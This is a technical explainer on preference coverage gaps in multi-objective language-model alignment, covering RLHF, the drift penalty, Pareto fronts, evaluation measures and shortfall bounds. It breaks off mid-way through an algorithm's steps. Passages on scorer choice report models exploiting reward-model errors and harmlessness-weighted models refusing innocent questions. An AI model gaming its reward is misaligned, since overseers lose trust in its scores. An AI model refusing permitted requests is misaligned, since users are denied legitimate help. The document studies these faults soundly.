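# Preference coverage gaps in multi-objective alignment

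## Background: training one model for several objectives

Multi-objective alignment trains language models to balance several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, in proportions that each user can choose. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method of fitting a model's answers to people's judgements, which usually optimises a single score. With several scores, each mix of qualities has its own best model. There are infinitely many mixes, so developers can train for only some of them. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), Mao, Shi and colleagues use the term "preference coverage gap" for the mixes that lie too far from any used in training, and argue that models serve these preferences unreliably.

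### One request, several good answers

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the example request "Summarize Romeo and Juliet". A student with two minutes before class might want the plot in a couple of sentences, one planning an essay might want every act, and a third might want a readable paragraph. All three type the same words, so a model that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint at least two of them.

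To train for such differences, researchers first need to score responses. A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. When several qualities matter, each one is an objective with its own score, and the list of scores is the reward vector, r(x, y), where x is the request and y is the response. Some teams build a separate reward model for each objective. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built three, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Wang and colleagues instead trained one network to output all the scores. Part of the training data was a set of 37,000 responses that annotators had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

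Suppose the model could write four summaries of the play, with the following invented scores out of ten. The last three columns combine the two scores under different weights, with the weight for helpfulness listed first.

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity | Weights (0.2, 0.8) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two sentences | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B: one paragraph | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
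| C: act by act | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| D: a rambling half page | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The pair of weights is a preference vector, w. Its components are non-negative and sum to 1, and each represents how important one objective is to the user. Weighted-sum scalarisation (or linear scalarisation) turns a reward vector r into a single number, w·r, by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. Response A has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 5/8, and C when it is above 5/8.

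D never wins, whatever the weights, because B is both more helpful and shorter. In multi-objective optimisation, surveyed in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B dominates D. The outcomes that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Here they are A, B and C, and moving from one to another always makes at least one objective worse. If all the weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum must lie on the front, since any outcome that dominated it would have a higher sum. However, some fronts contain points that no weighted sum selects.

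The same definitions apply to whole models if each model's reward vector is its average scores over many requests. Nobody knows the true front for whole models. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a better starting model, better data or a better training algorithm could push it outwards. A "front" in an experiment is therefore relative to a training procedure, and a fair comparison of two methods has to hold the rest of the procedure constant.

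Real models show the same kind of trade-off as the invented table. Wu and colleagues trained a model to answer factual questions from supplied passages, using three settings of the weight on relevance (0.4, 0.3 and 0.2) while holding factual accuracy at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. Divided by their totals, the weights run from the preference vector (0.33, 0.42, 0.25) to (0.20, 0.50, 0.30). Across this fairly small change, average answer length grew by 46 per cent. As measured by the reward models, the share of answer fragments free of irrelevance or repetition fell from 64 to 43 per cent, while the share of factually sound sentences rose from 76 to 86 per cent. When the team removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers.

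### Learning from comparisons without drifting too far

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases that RLHF usually has. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on good examples of the task. Next they sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. A response with a one-point lead has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one with a two-point lead has an 88 per cent chance. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

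Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. Their study shows how training on a single reward can fix a trade-off for all users. They note that whether a shorter or longer summary is better depends on how much one values conciseness against coverage, so they limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments). Their models still drifted towards longer summaries within that limit, and correcting for length reduced their advantage over human-written summaries by about five percentage points. Pooling the judgements of people who disagree has a related effect. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two users prefer one response and a third prefers the other, and a single reward fitted to all three follows the majority.

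A reward model only approximates human judgement and is fitted to a narrow range of text, so optimising hard against it in the third phase exploits its errors. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised against an early reward model, light optimisation made people like the summaries more, but further optimisation made people like them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase. The penalty keeps responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and discourages the model from collapsing onto a single stock answer.

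A language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability is called a policy, π. For a user with preference vector w, training aims to maximise the average, over requests x and over responses y drawn from π, of

w·r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) subtracts the penalty from each objective separately, which gives the same weighted total when the weights sum to 1.

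This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derive it for a single reward, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use it with the weighted sum in the reward's place:

π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( w·r(x, y) / β ) / Z_w(x).

The best policy for w multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted score. It then divides each product by Z_w(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses to x, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

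For a fixed request, dividing the objective by −β turns maximising into minimising. The quantity to minimise is then the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − w·r(x, y)/β. By the definition of π_w, the last two terms equal −log π_w(y | x) − log Z_w(x), so the quantity is the KL divergence of π from π_w, minus log Z_w(x). The log Z_w(x) term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_w are identical, so π_w is the optimum. In practice, a training run only approaches π_w, and estimating Z_w(x) takes a great deal of computation because it sums over every text the model could produce.

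The four summaries of the play show what β does. Suppose the reference model favours long answers, with probabilities of 10 per cent for A, 20 for B, 50 for C and 20 for D, and the user weights the two objectives equally, so that B has the best weighted score. With a strong penalty, β = 4, the optimal policy still writes C most often (48 per cent of the time) and B only a quarter of the time. At β = 1, B is slightly more likely than C, at 43 per cent to 40. At β = 0.25, the policy writes B 95 per cent of the time. The penalty also makes the optimal policy's probabilities change gradually with the weights, whereas the winner in the table switches abruptly from B to A when the weight on helpfulness drops below 1/3. At β = 1 and weights (0.2, 0.8), for example, A has a probability of 47 per cent and B still has 42.

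### Two ways to write a preference

Much of the literature represents preferences as above, with weights that sum to 1. Wang and colleagues instead represent a preference as a direction, given by a vector v of length 1, so the squares of its components sum to 1. The score of a response is then v·r. With two objectives, a single angle θ specifies the direction, and Mao and colleagues use this form, v = (cos θ, sin θ).

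Dividing a preference vector by its length gives a direction. The preference vector w = (4/7, 3/7) on helpfulness and brevity has length √(16 + 9)/7 = 5/7, so its direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). Dividing v by the sum of its components, 1.4, gives w again. A direction can have negative components, which mean that the user wants less of something. If the second reward measures verbosity instead of brevity, the same user's direction is (0.8, −0.6), at an angle of about −37 degrees. Wang and colleagues use this direction as their example of a preference for helpful but less wordy answers. Dividing it by the sum of its components gives (4, −3), which is not a valid preference vector, so one has to reverse the sign of the verbosity score before converting.

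Both forms rank responses identically, since v·r is w·r times a positive constant. They can still lead to different policies under the drift penalty, because β sets the penalty's weight relative to the score. In this example v·r is 1.4 times w·r, so training on v with β = 1.4 has the same optimal policy as training on w with β = 1. With two objectives, the factor ranges from 1, when one objective has all the weight, to about 1.41, when the weights are equal. A developer who switches from w to v without changing β therefore loosens the penalty most for users who weight the objectives most equally.

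### Three ways to serve many preferences

The direct approach, called multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), is to train a separate model for each preference. Each run takes one preference vector, applies RLHF to the weighted sum it defines, and stores the resulting model. The drawback is that N preferences need N training runs and N stored models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured the training time for a seven-billion-parameter model with two objectives, harmlessness and helpfulness. Eleven runs, one for each step of 0.1 in the weights, took 102 hours on a high-end graphics processor (GPU), or a little over nine hours each.

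That is a manageable amount of computation, but it grows quickly with the number of objectives. A grid with the same spacing has 66 preference vectors for three objectives, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. At nine GPU hours a run, four objectives would take more than 2,500 GPU hours, and some runs take far longer. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for one run on a model of similar size in 2020. A coarser grid needs fewer runs, but Rame and colleagues think the grid has to be fine because small changes in preference can change the best solution considerably. Zhou and colleagues replace reinforcement learning with a simpler procedure that uses about a third of the computation, but they still train a new model for every preference vector.

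Another approach uses less compute by training a few experts, typically one per objective, and combining them on demand. Rame and colleagues average the experts' parameters in proportions that match the user's weights, so two objectives need two training runs regardless of the number of users. This took 18.5 GPU hours in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. The combination rule produces the models between the experts, and no training run has optimised them.

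The remaining approach trains one conditioned model, which receives the preference as part of its input. Lee and colleagues state the preference in words before the request, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and vary the numbers during training. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model listed species if helpfulness had all the weight, added advice about local laws and licences if the weights were equal, and declined to answer if harmlessness had all the weight. Training took just under nine GPU hours, less than a tenth of the GPU time needed for the eleven separate models. Users can enter any weights, including ones that never came up in training.

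## What a coverage gap is and how it is measured

Mao and colleagues define the coverage gap by subtraction. Take every preference direction that a user might have, then remove the trained directions and everything within a distance ε of them. The gap is what remains:

Gap = V_user \ N_ε(V_train).

V_user is the set of all users' directions, and V_train is the set of trained ones. N_ε(V_train) contains every direction within ε of a trained one, and the backslash means "without". With two objectives, V_user is a circle of radius 1, and the natural distance between two directions is the angle between them.

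### A worked example on the circle

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and brevity, a developer trains at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and ε is 10 degrees. Training then covers the directions from −10 to 10 degrees, from 35 to 55 and from 80 to 100. Three arcs remain uncovered:

- 10 to 35 degrees, where users put between 59 and 85 per cent of the weight on helpfulness;
- 55 to 80 degrees, where they put between 59 and 85 per cent of the weight on brevity;
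- 100 to 350 degrees, where they want less of at least one of the two.

The arcs add up to 300 of the 360 degrees. If no user has a negative weight, V_user shrinks to the quarter circle from 0 to 90 degrees, and the gap shrinks to 50 of those 90 degrees. Raising ε to 22.5 degrees then closes the gap without any change to the model. Mao and colleagues do not fix a value for ε, so the size of a gap means little unless both ε and V_user are given.

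The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured in angles or weights. Turning 10 degrees from pure helpfulness moves 15 percentage points of weight to brevity, while turning 10 degrees from equal weights moves only 9.

The definition works best for a short list of trained directions. Lee and colleagues instead draw new weights throughout training, from a distribution that gives every region some probability. In a long enough run, every preference has a draw within ε of it, so the formal gap is empty even if training sampled some regions only a handful of times. The definition also works poorly for two of the three models that Mao and colleagues test, which were trained without preference directions. For these models, V_train is empty and the gap is the whole circle, so a test direction's angle cannot measure its distance from training.

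### Distance and shortfall

The definition describes only where preferences lie. Whether users in the gap get worse answers is a separate claim, which Mao and colleagues introduce as an assumption: directions nearer the average trained direction produce higher-scoring responses, with each response scored by the direction it was written for. Even if this is true, a low score need not mean bad service, because some combinations of wishes are harder to satisfy than others. What matters to a user is the shortfall,

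shortfall(w) = V*(w) − w·J(w).

J(w) is the average reward vector of the model's responses for preference w, and V*(w) is the highest weighted score that the same kind of model could reach for w. Researchers can estimate V*(w) by training a separate model for w alone, but that model may not reach the maximum. Lee and colleagues found that their single conditioned model matched or beat separately trained ones, which would make the estimated shortfall zero or negative.

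A preference far from every trained direction can still have no shortfall. Of the four summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*, the one-paragraph summary B has the best weighted score whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 1/3 and 5/8. A user with weights (0.35, 0.65) has a direction of about 62 degrees, which is 17 degrees from the nearest trained direction and inside the gap from the example above. If a model has learned to write B at 45 degrees, writing B for this user also gives them the best of the four summaries. The same thing happens in larger problems. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that developers who step through weights naively may learn the same policy several times.

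Distance matters least when the objectives barely conflict. Lee and colleagues measured conflict by checking how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed 26 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so a gain on one objective usually lowers the score on the other. One pair of summarisation reward models agreed 44 per cent of the time. On that pair, even models trained separately for each preference had similar average scores, so it made little difference which preferences a developer trained on.

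A model can also serve a preference badly even when it was trained on that preference. Lee and colleagues re-implemented MO-ODPO, an existing method that draws training preferences from the whole range of weights. Their model gave almost the same results whatever preference the user specified, and more passes through the data improved the results slightly without making them more varied. The original experiments did produce varied results, so Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller base model and less compute-intensive fine-tuning.

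### Interpolation and extrapolation

A preference lies inside the trained range if it is a weighted average of trained preference vectors. A model interpolates to serve preferences inside this range and extrapolates to serve those outside it. In the circle example, preferences in the two 25-degree arcs require interpolation, and those in the 250-degree arc require extrapolation. If a model's objectives are helpfulness and verbosity, and all its trained directions have non-negative components, it must extrapolate to serve a user who wants helpful but less wordy answers.

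He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, call a preference "unseen" if its weights are valid but do not appear in the training set. Their training set for two objectives runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Because this set includes both endpoints, every valid weight vector is a weighted average of trained ones, and they note that extrapolation is impossible under their definition. They test the conditioned model on four random sets of preferences whose weights are multiples of 0.01.

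These tests use preferences close to the trained ones, since every valid preference is within 0.05 in weight, or 6 degrees in angle, of a trained one. With ε at 10 degrees, the training grid leaves no coverage gap among non-negative weights. Good results on these "unseen" preferences therefore show that the model interpolates smoothly over short distances, but not how it handles wider gaps or negative weights.

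Interpolation can also cover long distances. If a developer trains one expert per objective, every valid preference lies inside the trained range. But with two objectives, a user who weights them equally is 45 degrees from the nearest expert, and this angle grows to 55 degrees with three objectives and 63 degrees with five.

### Measures of service

Researchers usually test a model on a set W of preferences and record the average reward vector J(w) for each. The weighted score s(w) = w·J(w) is what a user with preference w gets. Lee and colleagues use three measures built from it:

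- inner product: the average of s(w) over all w in W;
- minimum scalarised return: the lowest s(w) in W;
- preference gap: the highest s(w) minus the lowest.

The preference gap is a difference between scores, and is not the same thing as the coverage gap.

The fourth measure, hypervolume, does not use the weights. It starts from a reference point that is worse than the outcomes in every objective. Each outcome J(w) defines a box with opposite corners at the reference point and the outcome. The hypervolume is the total volume the boxes cover, counting overlaps once. With two objectives, it is an area. *UniARM* (2026) uses hypervolume to measure the quality and spread of the outcomes, and the inner product to measure how well they match the preferences.

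Work on multi-objective reinforcement learning often uses expected utility instead. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the formula is

EU(F) = average over w of max { w·v : v in F },

where F is the set of outcomes that the system can produce. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) allows any utility function in place of w·v. The maximum assumes that each user gets the best available outcome. That is reasonable if users choose from a menu of models, but a conditioned model receives the weights and may respond with the wrong outcome. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore averages w·J(w), the score that the model actually delivers when given w. This is the inner product again, with an explicit assumption about how common each preference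 is.

Unlike these measures, utility loss compares the user's score with the best attainable one. With weighted-sum utilities, it is the shortfall. The expected utility loss is the average shortfall over users, and the maximum utility loss is the largest shortfall. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out that the average requires knowing how users' utility functions are distributed. The maximum does not require this, but both need an estimate of V*(w), which is probably why papers on language models seldom report them.

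The ε-indicator is an alternative worst-case measure that needs no weights (its ε is unrelated to the one in the gap's definition). Each point on the true Pareto front has a smallest amount that must be added to every component of one of the model's outcomes for that outcome to match the point. The indicator is the largest of these amounts over the whole front. Since the weights sum to 1, no user's shortfall can exceed the indicator if each user gets the model's best outcome for them. Shortfalls can be larger if the model gives users the wrong outcomes. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* also uses the average of these amounts as an approximate upper bound on the expected loss.

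### What hypervolume hides

Three invented systems each have two objectives. The first gives everyone the outcome (0.7, 0.7). The second has two outcomes, (1, 0.286) and (0.286, 1), and gives each user the one that suits them better. The third has the same two outcomes but gives each user the one that suits them worse. With reference point (0, 0), the single outcome has a hypervolume of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The pair has a hypervolume of 0.286 + 0.286 − 0.286², which is also 0.49.

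A user who weights the objectives equally gets 0.70 from the first system and 0.643 from the second. A user who cares about only one objective gets 0.70 from the first and 1 from the second. The table gives the other measures, assuming that users are spread evenly over the weights and that only these three outcomes are attainable.

| Measure | One outcome for everyone | Two outcomes, well matched | Two outcomes, swapped |
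|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility (best outcome chosen) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Inner product | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Minimum scalarised return | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Preference gap | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Expected utility loss | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.36 |
| Maximum utility loss | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

Hypervolume does not distinguish the three systems, even though the third gives almost everyone the wrong answer. Expected utility does not reflect the swap either, because its formula picks the best outcome for the user. The preference gap is smallest for the system that ignores its users' wishes, so Lee and colleagues warn against using that measure alone.

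The minimum scalarised return and the maximum utility loss rank the first two systems differently. The single outcome has the higher minimum return, at 0.70 compared with 0.64 for the pair. However, some users lose 0.30 with the single outcome, while nobody loses more than 0.06 with the pair. The maximum utility loss is the better guide to who is served worse than they could be.

The choice of reference point can also change which of two systems has the larger hypervolume. Moving it from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) gives the pair the larger value (3.49 against 2.89), while moving it to (0.2, 0.2) gives the single outcome the larger value (0.25 against 0.13). Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst score that any compared method gets on each objective, so adding one poor method to a comparison can change how the others rank.

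Reported hypervolumes are hard to compare across experiments. For harmlessness and helpfulness, He and colleagues report hypervolumes of 10.2 on the training preferences and between 13.3 and 15.6 on the four unseen sets. They advise against comparing these figures because the unseen preferences do not span the whole front. But missing parts of the front would lower the hypervolume, and the unseen sets have higher values, so something else must differ, possibly the reference point. Their conclusion that hypervolume does not degrade on unseen preferences therefore has no baseline. Their comparison with a rival method is sounder because it uses the same unseen sets for both, and their model had the larger hypervolume every time.

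Measures based on weighted scores have their own weakness, since they depend on where each objective's zero is set. That choice is arbitrary for a reward model fitted to comparisons, because only differences between rewards affect the preferences it predicts. Suppose a perfect system gives every user the best of the three invented outcomes. Its minimum scalarised return is 0.70, for users with roughly equal weights, and its preference gap is 0.30. Now add 1 to every score on the first objective. The responses are unchanged, but the preference gap rises to 1, and users who care only about the second objective now have the lowest score. The shortfall remains zero for everyone because the added constant cancels.

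Averages have a different weakness, because a policy can have the better average while sacrificing a small region of preferences, as Lee and colleagues prove. If 90 per cent of users score 0.8 and the rest score 0.5, the average is 0.77. A policy that gives the same two groups 0.7 and 0.6 averages only 0.69, although its worst-served users do better. In their summarisation results, a conditioned model called Panacea came narrowly first of five methods on inner product but last on the other three measures. Its weighted scores ranged from about −0.6 for the worst-served preference to 2.5 for the best-served, and the high scores lifted its average.

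### Whether the model follows the stated preference

Because hypervolume ignores the weights, a model can score well on it without responding to them. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, make this criticism and propose measuring controllability, meaning how reliably a change in the weights changes behaviour in the intended way. For each objective, they compare the ranking of the test preferences by weight with the ranking by reward. A common statistic for this is Kendall's tau:

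τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

A pair of test preferences is concordant if the one with the larger weight on the objective also gets the larger reward. A value of 1 means that every pair is concordant, and values near 0 mean that the weights have no consistent effect on the reward.

He and colleagues use a variant that ranks outcomes by the angle of the reward vector. Their model scored 1 on both two-objective tasks, including all the unseen sets. With three objectives, they computed tau separately for each and found weaker control, with scores of 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour.

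Tau depends only on order, so a model that moves from (0.70, 0.70) to (0.71, 0.69) as the weights go from one extreme to the other can still score 1. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) adds two checks. Span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average score across the test preferences, so it would show how little the scores change in this example. Reversals counts the steps at which an objective's weight rises but its score falls.

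Another approach compares the direction of the reward vector with that of the preference vector. *Beyond Compromise* calls this preference compliance and measures it by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they are parallel. This measure can give a better outcome a lower score. For a user who cares only about the first objective, the outcome (1, 0.286) scores 0.96, while (0.5, 0) scores 1 despite being worse on both objectives.

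There is disagreement about what the weights mean. If they represent how much each quality matters, the user wants the highest weighted score and does not mind extra brevity that leaves the other qualities no worse. If they represent the proportions that the response should have, the extra brevity is a mistake. The shortfall treats weights as measures of importance. He and colleagues lean towards proportions, since part of their training objective pushes the normalised rewards to match the weights, and they stress that higher rewards are not always better.

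A policy's individual answers can also be less reliable than its set of outcomes suggests. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a policy can have a high hypervolume even if it comes close to the Pareto front only some of the time. They also measure the proportion of a policy's outcomes that are not dominated by any of its other outcomes. When this proportion is low, many users got an outcome that was worse on at least one objective, and better on none, than one the same policy produced for someone else.

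### Choosing the test preferences and the scorer

The usual test set for two objectives is the grid that He and colleagues train on, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Lee and colleagues use it, as does *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the method that trains one model per preference used exactly these eleven preferences, so every test user was at distance zero from training. Such a test measures performance on trained preferences and cannot reveal a coverage gap. The main results of He and colleagues have the same limitation, so their additional tests on unseen weights are needed to check for a gap.

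A grid can also make the worst case look better than it is. The lowest score among eleven preferences is never below the lowest among all preferences, and the largest shortfall on the grid is never above the true maximum. If scores drop sharply only for weights between 0.52 and 0.58, the grid misses the drop.

Evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced outcomes. Of the four summaries, the two-sentence one is best for four of the grid's eleven weights, the single paragraph for three and the act-by-act account for four, so the eleven tests cover only three outcomes. An average over the grid also treats all its preferences as equally common. If most real users want nearly equal weights, the system with the single outcome (0.7, 0.7) serves them better than the pair does, despite its lower average in the table.

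More objectives make the problem worse because an evenly spaced test grid grows as fast as a training grid. With three objectives, a grid with steps of 0.1 has 66 preferences, but Lee and colleagues tested 13 and He and colleagues tested 11. Drawing test weights at random, separately from the training preferences, and recording their distance from those preferences would test more directly whether models serve distant preferences less well.

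The choice of scorer matters as much as the choice of preferences. If the same reward model is used for training and testing, a model can score well by exploiting the reward model's errors. Lee and colleagues checked for this by re-scoring existing responses with reward models that were not used in training. Their method still scored highest, but Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model on prompts that state target reward scores, fell well behind the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

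The new scorers also revealed a fault in every method trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, while the new one penalised them. Even models trained specifically for such weights had this fault. It did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing is usually right.

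Some studies use another language model as a judge instead. Mao and colleagues tell the judge the user's weights and report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which it prefers the answer chosen by their selection method to one from a baseline. A win rate shows which of two answers the judge prefers, but not how far either falls short of the best attainable one. It also varies with the judge. For one model on the UltraFeedback dataset at 45 degrees, the win rate was 69 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 58 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

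## How much a user loses between trained preferences

The case against training on a finite set of preferences rests on four claims:

- users' wishes spread over the preference space, so many of them lie far from every trained preference;
- a policy trained for one preference scores worse on another than a policy trained for that other preference would;
- the loss is big enough to matter;
- more training cannot remove it cheaply.

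The conclusion depends on all four claims. If nearly everyone wanted the same mix of objectives, one trained preference would be enough. Only evidence about people can show how much their preferences vary. The claims about loss and cost depend mostly on the shape of the Pareto front and the number of objectives, so they can be tested mathematically.

### A bound on the shortfall

Suppose policy j is optimal for the preference w_j, with average reward vector J_j. A user arrives with a different preference w, for which the best policy would have reward vector J*. If this user gets policy j, the shortfall is

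w·J* − w·J_j = w·(J* − J_j).

Since policy j is the best one for w_j, J* cannot score higher than J_j under w_j. So w_j·(J* − J_j) is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the shortfall cannot make the total smaller:

shortfall ≤ (w − w_j)·(J* − J_j) ≤ ‖w − w_j‖ · ‖J* − J_j‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. With several trained policies, the bound holds for each, so a user who gets the best of them loses no more than the smallest bound.

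The loss is therefore small if either the preferences or the outcomes are close together. This weakens one argument for a fine grid of training preferences, which is that small changes in preference can change the best solution considerably. Of the four summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*, the best one switches from the paragraph B to the two-sentence A when the weight on helpfulness drops below 1/3. But A and B have the same weighted score at exactly 1/3, so a user just below that weight who still gets B loses almost nothing. At a weight of 0.3, the user gets a score of 6.7 instead of 6.9.

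On a smoothly curved front, the best outcome moves roughly in proportion to the change in preference. Both lengths in the bound then shrink together, and the shortfall shrinks with the square of the distance to the nearest trained preference, so halving that distance cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

### A quarter-circle front

Suppose there are two objectives and a front consisting of the points (cos φ, sin φ), with φ from 0 to 90 degrees. A user whose preference direction has angle θ gets the highest score, 1, at the point with the same angle. A policy trained for a direction δ degrees away gives this user a score of cos δ, so the loss is 1 − cos δ. If the trained directions are evenly spaced and include 0 and 90 degrees, the users who lose the most are halfway between neighbouring directions.

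| Trained directions | Largest angle to the nearest | Worst loss | Average loss | Bound on the worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 0.293 | 0.100 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 22.5° | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 11.25° | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| 9 | 5.6° | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The averages assume that users are spread evenly over the angles. On this front, the bound is always exactly twice the true loss. If only the two single-objective experts are trained and each user gets the better one, the worst-placed user loses 29 per cent of the attainable score. Training one more direction in the middle cuts this loss to under 8 per cent, and training seven directions in total cuts it to under 1 per cent.

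Training at 0, 45 and 90 degrees with a 10-degree radius left 50 of the 90 degrees in the coverage gap. On the quarter circle, users in that gap lose between 1.5 and 7.6 per cent. So more than half of the preference space can be uncovered without any user losing much.

Whether such a loss matters depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the circle has a radius of five points on the reward models' scale, and a user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their own weighted score as the reward. With two trained directions, the worst-placed user would choose the ideal answer 81 per cent of the time over the one they get. The figure falls to 59 per cent with three directions and 52 per cent with five, which is close to chance.

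Users outside the trained range can lose far more than users within it. Suppose the attainable outcomes fill the whole disc, so that negative weights make sense, and the three trained directions stay the same. A user at −37 degrees, who wants more of one quality and somewhat less of the other, loses 0.2. A user at 225 degrees, who wants less of both, is 135 degrees from the nearest trained direction and loses 1.71, which leaves a score below zero. Adding directions between 0 and 90 degrees reduces neither loss.

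Other smooth fronts behave similarly over short distances. The loss is about Rδ²/2, where δ is in radians and R is the front's local radius of curvature (the radius of the circle that best fits the front at that point). A flatter stretch has a larger R, so the same change in preference moves the best outcome further and causes a greater loss.

### The effect of the drift penalty

The derivation of the bound carries over to the penalised score that RLHF maximises, because the penalties cancel in the subtraction. There is also an exact formula. A policy π falls short of the best penalised score for w by β times the KL divergence of π from π_w, so a user with preference w who gets the optimal policy for w_j loses

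β · KL(π_{w_j} ‖ π_w).

This example uses the four summaries, the reference probabilities from earlier and β = 1. Under the optimal policy for equal weights, a user whose weight on helpfulness is 0.4 has a penalised loss of 0.10. The loss is 0.39 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.85 at 0.2. Doubling the distance from equal weights multiplies the loss by nearly four, and tripling it multiplies the loss by a little over eight.

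This supports the claim that a policy does worse on preferences it was not trained for. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so a user loses something whenever their weights differ from the trained ones in a way that changes the relative scores of possible responses. The loss is tiny when the user's preference is close to the trained one.

The raw weighted scores, which leave out the penalty, differ by more, at 0.28, 0.84 and 1.58 for the same three users. The bound does not cover these differences, because a policy trained with the penalty does not have the highest raw score even for the preference it was trained on. So even with perfect training, an experiment that reports only raw rewards can show a loss that falls more slowly than the square of the distance.

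### When a finite set is exactly enough

A few policies are enough to cover a front with only a few corners. The four summaries are an example when there is no drift penalty. If a developer trains at weights (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), the three policies write A, B and C. One of these is the best response for every user with non-negative weights, so the shortfall is zero even for users far from any trained preference.

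*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* defines the convex hull as the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for at least one weight vector. A convex coverage set is any part of the hull that still contains a best policy for every weight vector, and it can be much smaller. For example, a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has average scores (4, 8). It ties with A and B when the weight on helpfulness is 1/3, so it belongs to the hull, as does every other mixture of the two. The hull is therefore infinite, but A, B and C form a convex coverage set. Such a set omits any point of the Pareto front that maximises no weighted sum, but users lose nothing by this as long as their wishes are weighted sums.

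A language model's front probably has more corners than this, because its outcome is an average over many requests, and each request can have its own switching points. If 1,000 requests each had three best responses, like the play, and no two requests switched at the same weights, their average would have 2,001 corners. Most of those corners would be very slight, so the front would look almost smooth, and the drift penalty would round it further. With a small set of policies, users would then lose a little rather than nothing.

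### Finding the corners with optimistic linear support

A developer does not know in advance where the corners are. Optimistic linear support is an algorithm that finds them by choosing each new training preference on the basis of the earlier runs. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, describe it for control problems, where an agent takes a sequence of actions. It has five steps:

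1. Put the extreme weight vectors, each with all its weight on one objective, in a queue with top priority.
2. Take the preference with the highest priority, train a policy for it, and record the policy's reward vector.
3. If the vector is new, find the corner weights it creates. With two objectives, these are the weights at which the best policy so far changes from one to another.
4. For each corner weight, work out how much a new policy could improve the score there at most, and add the weight to the queue with this figure as its priority.
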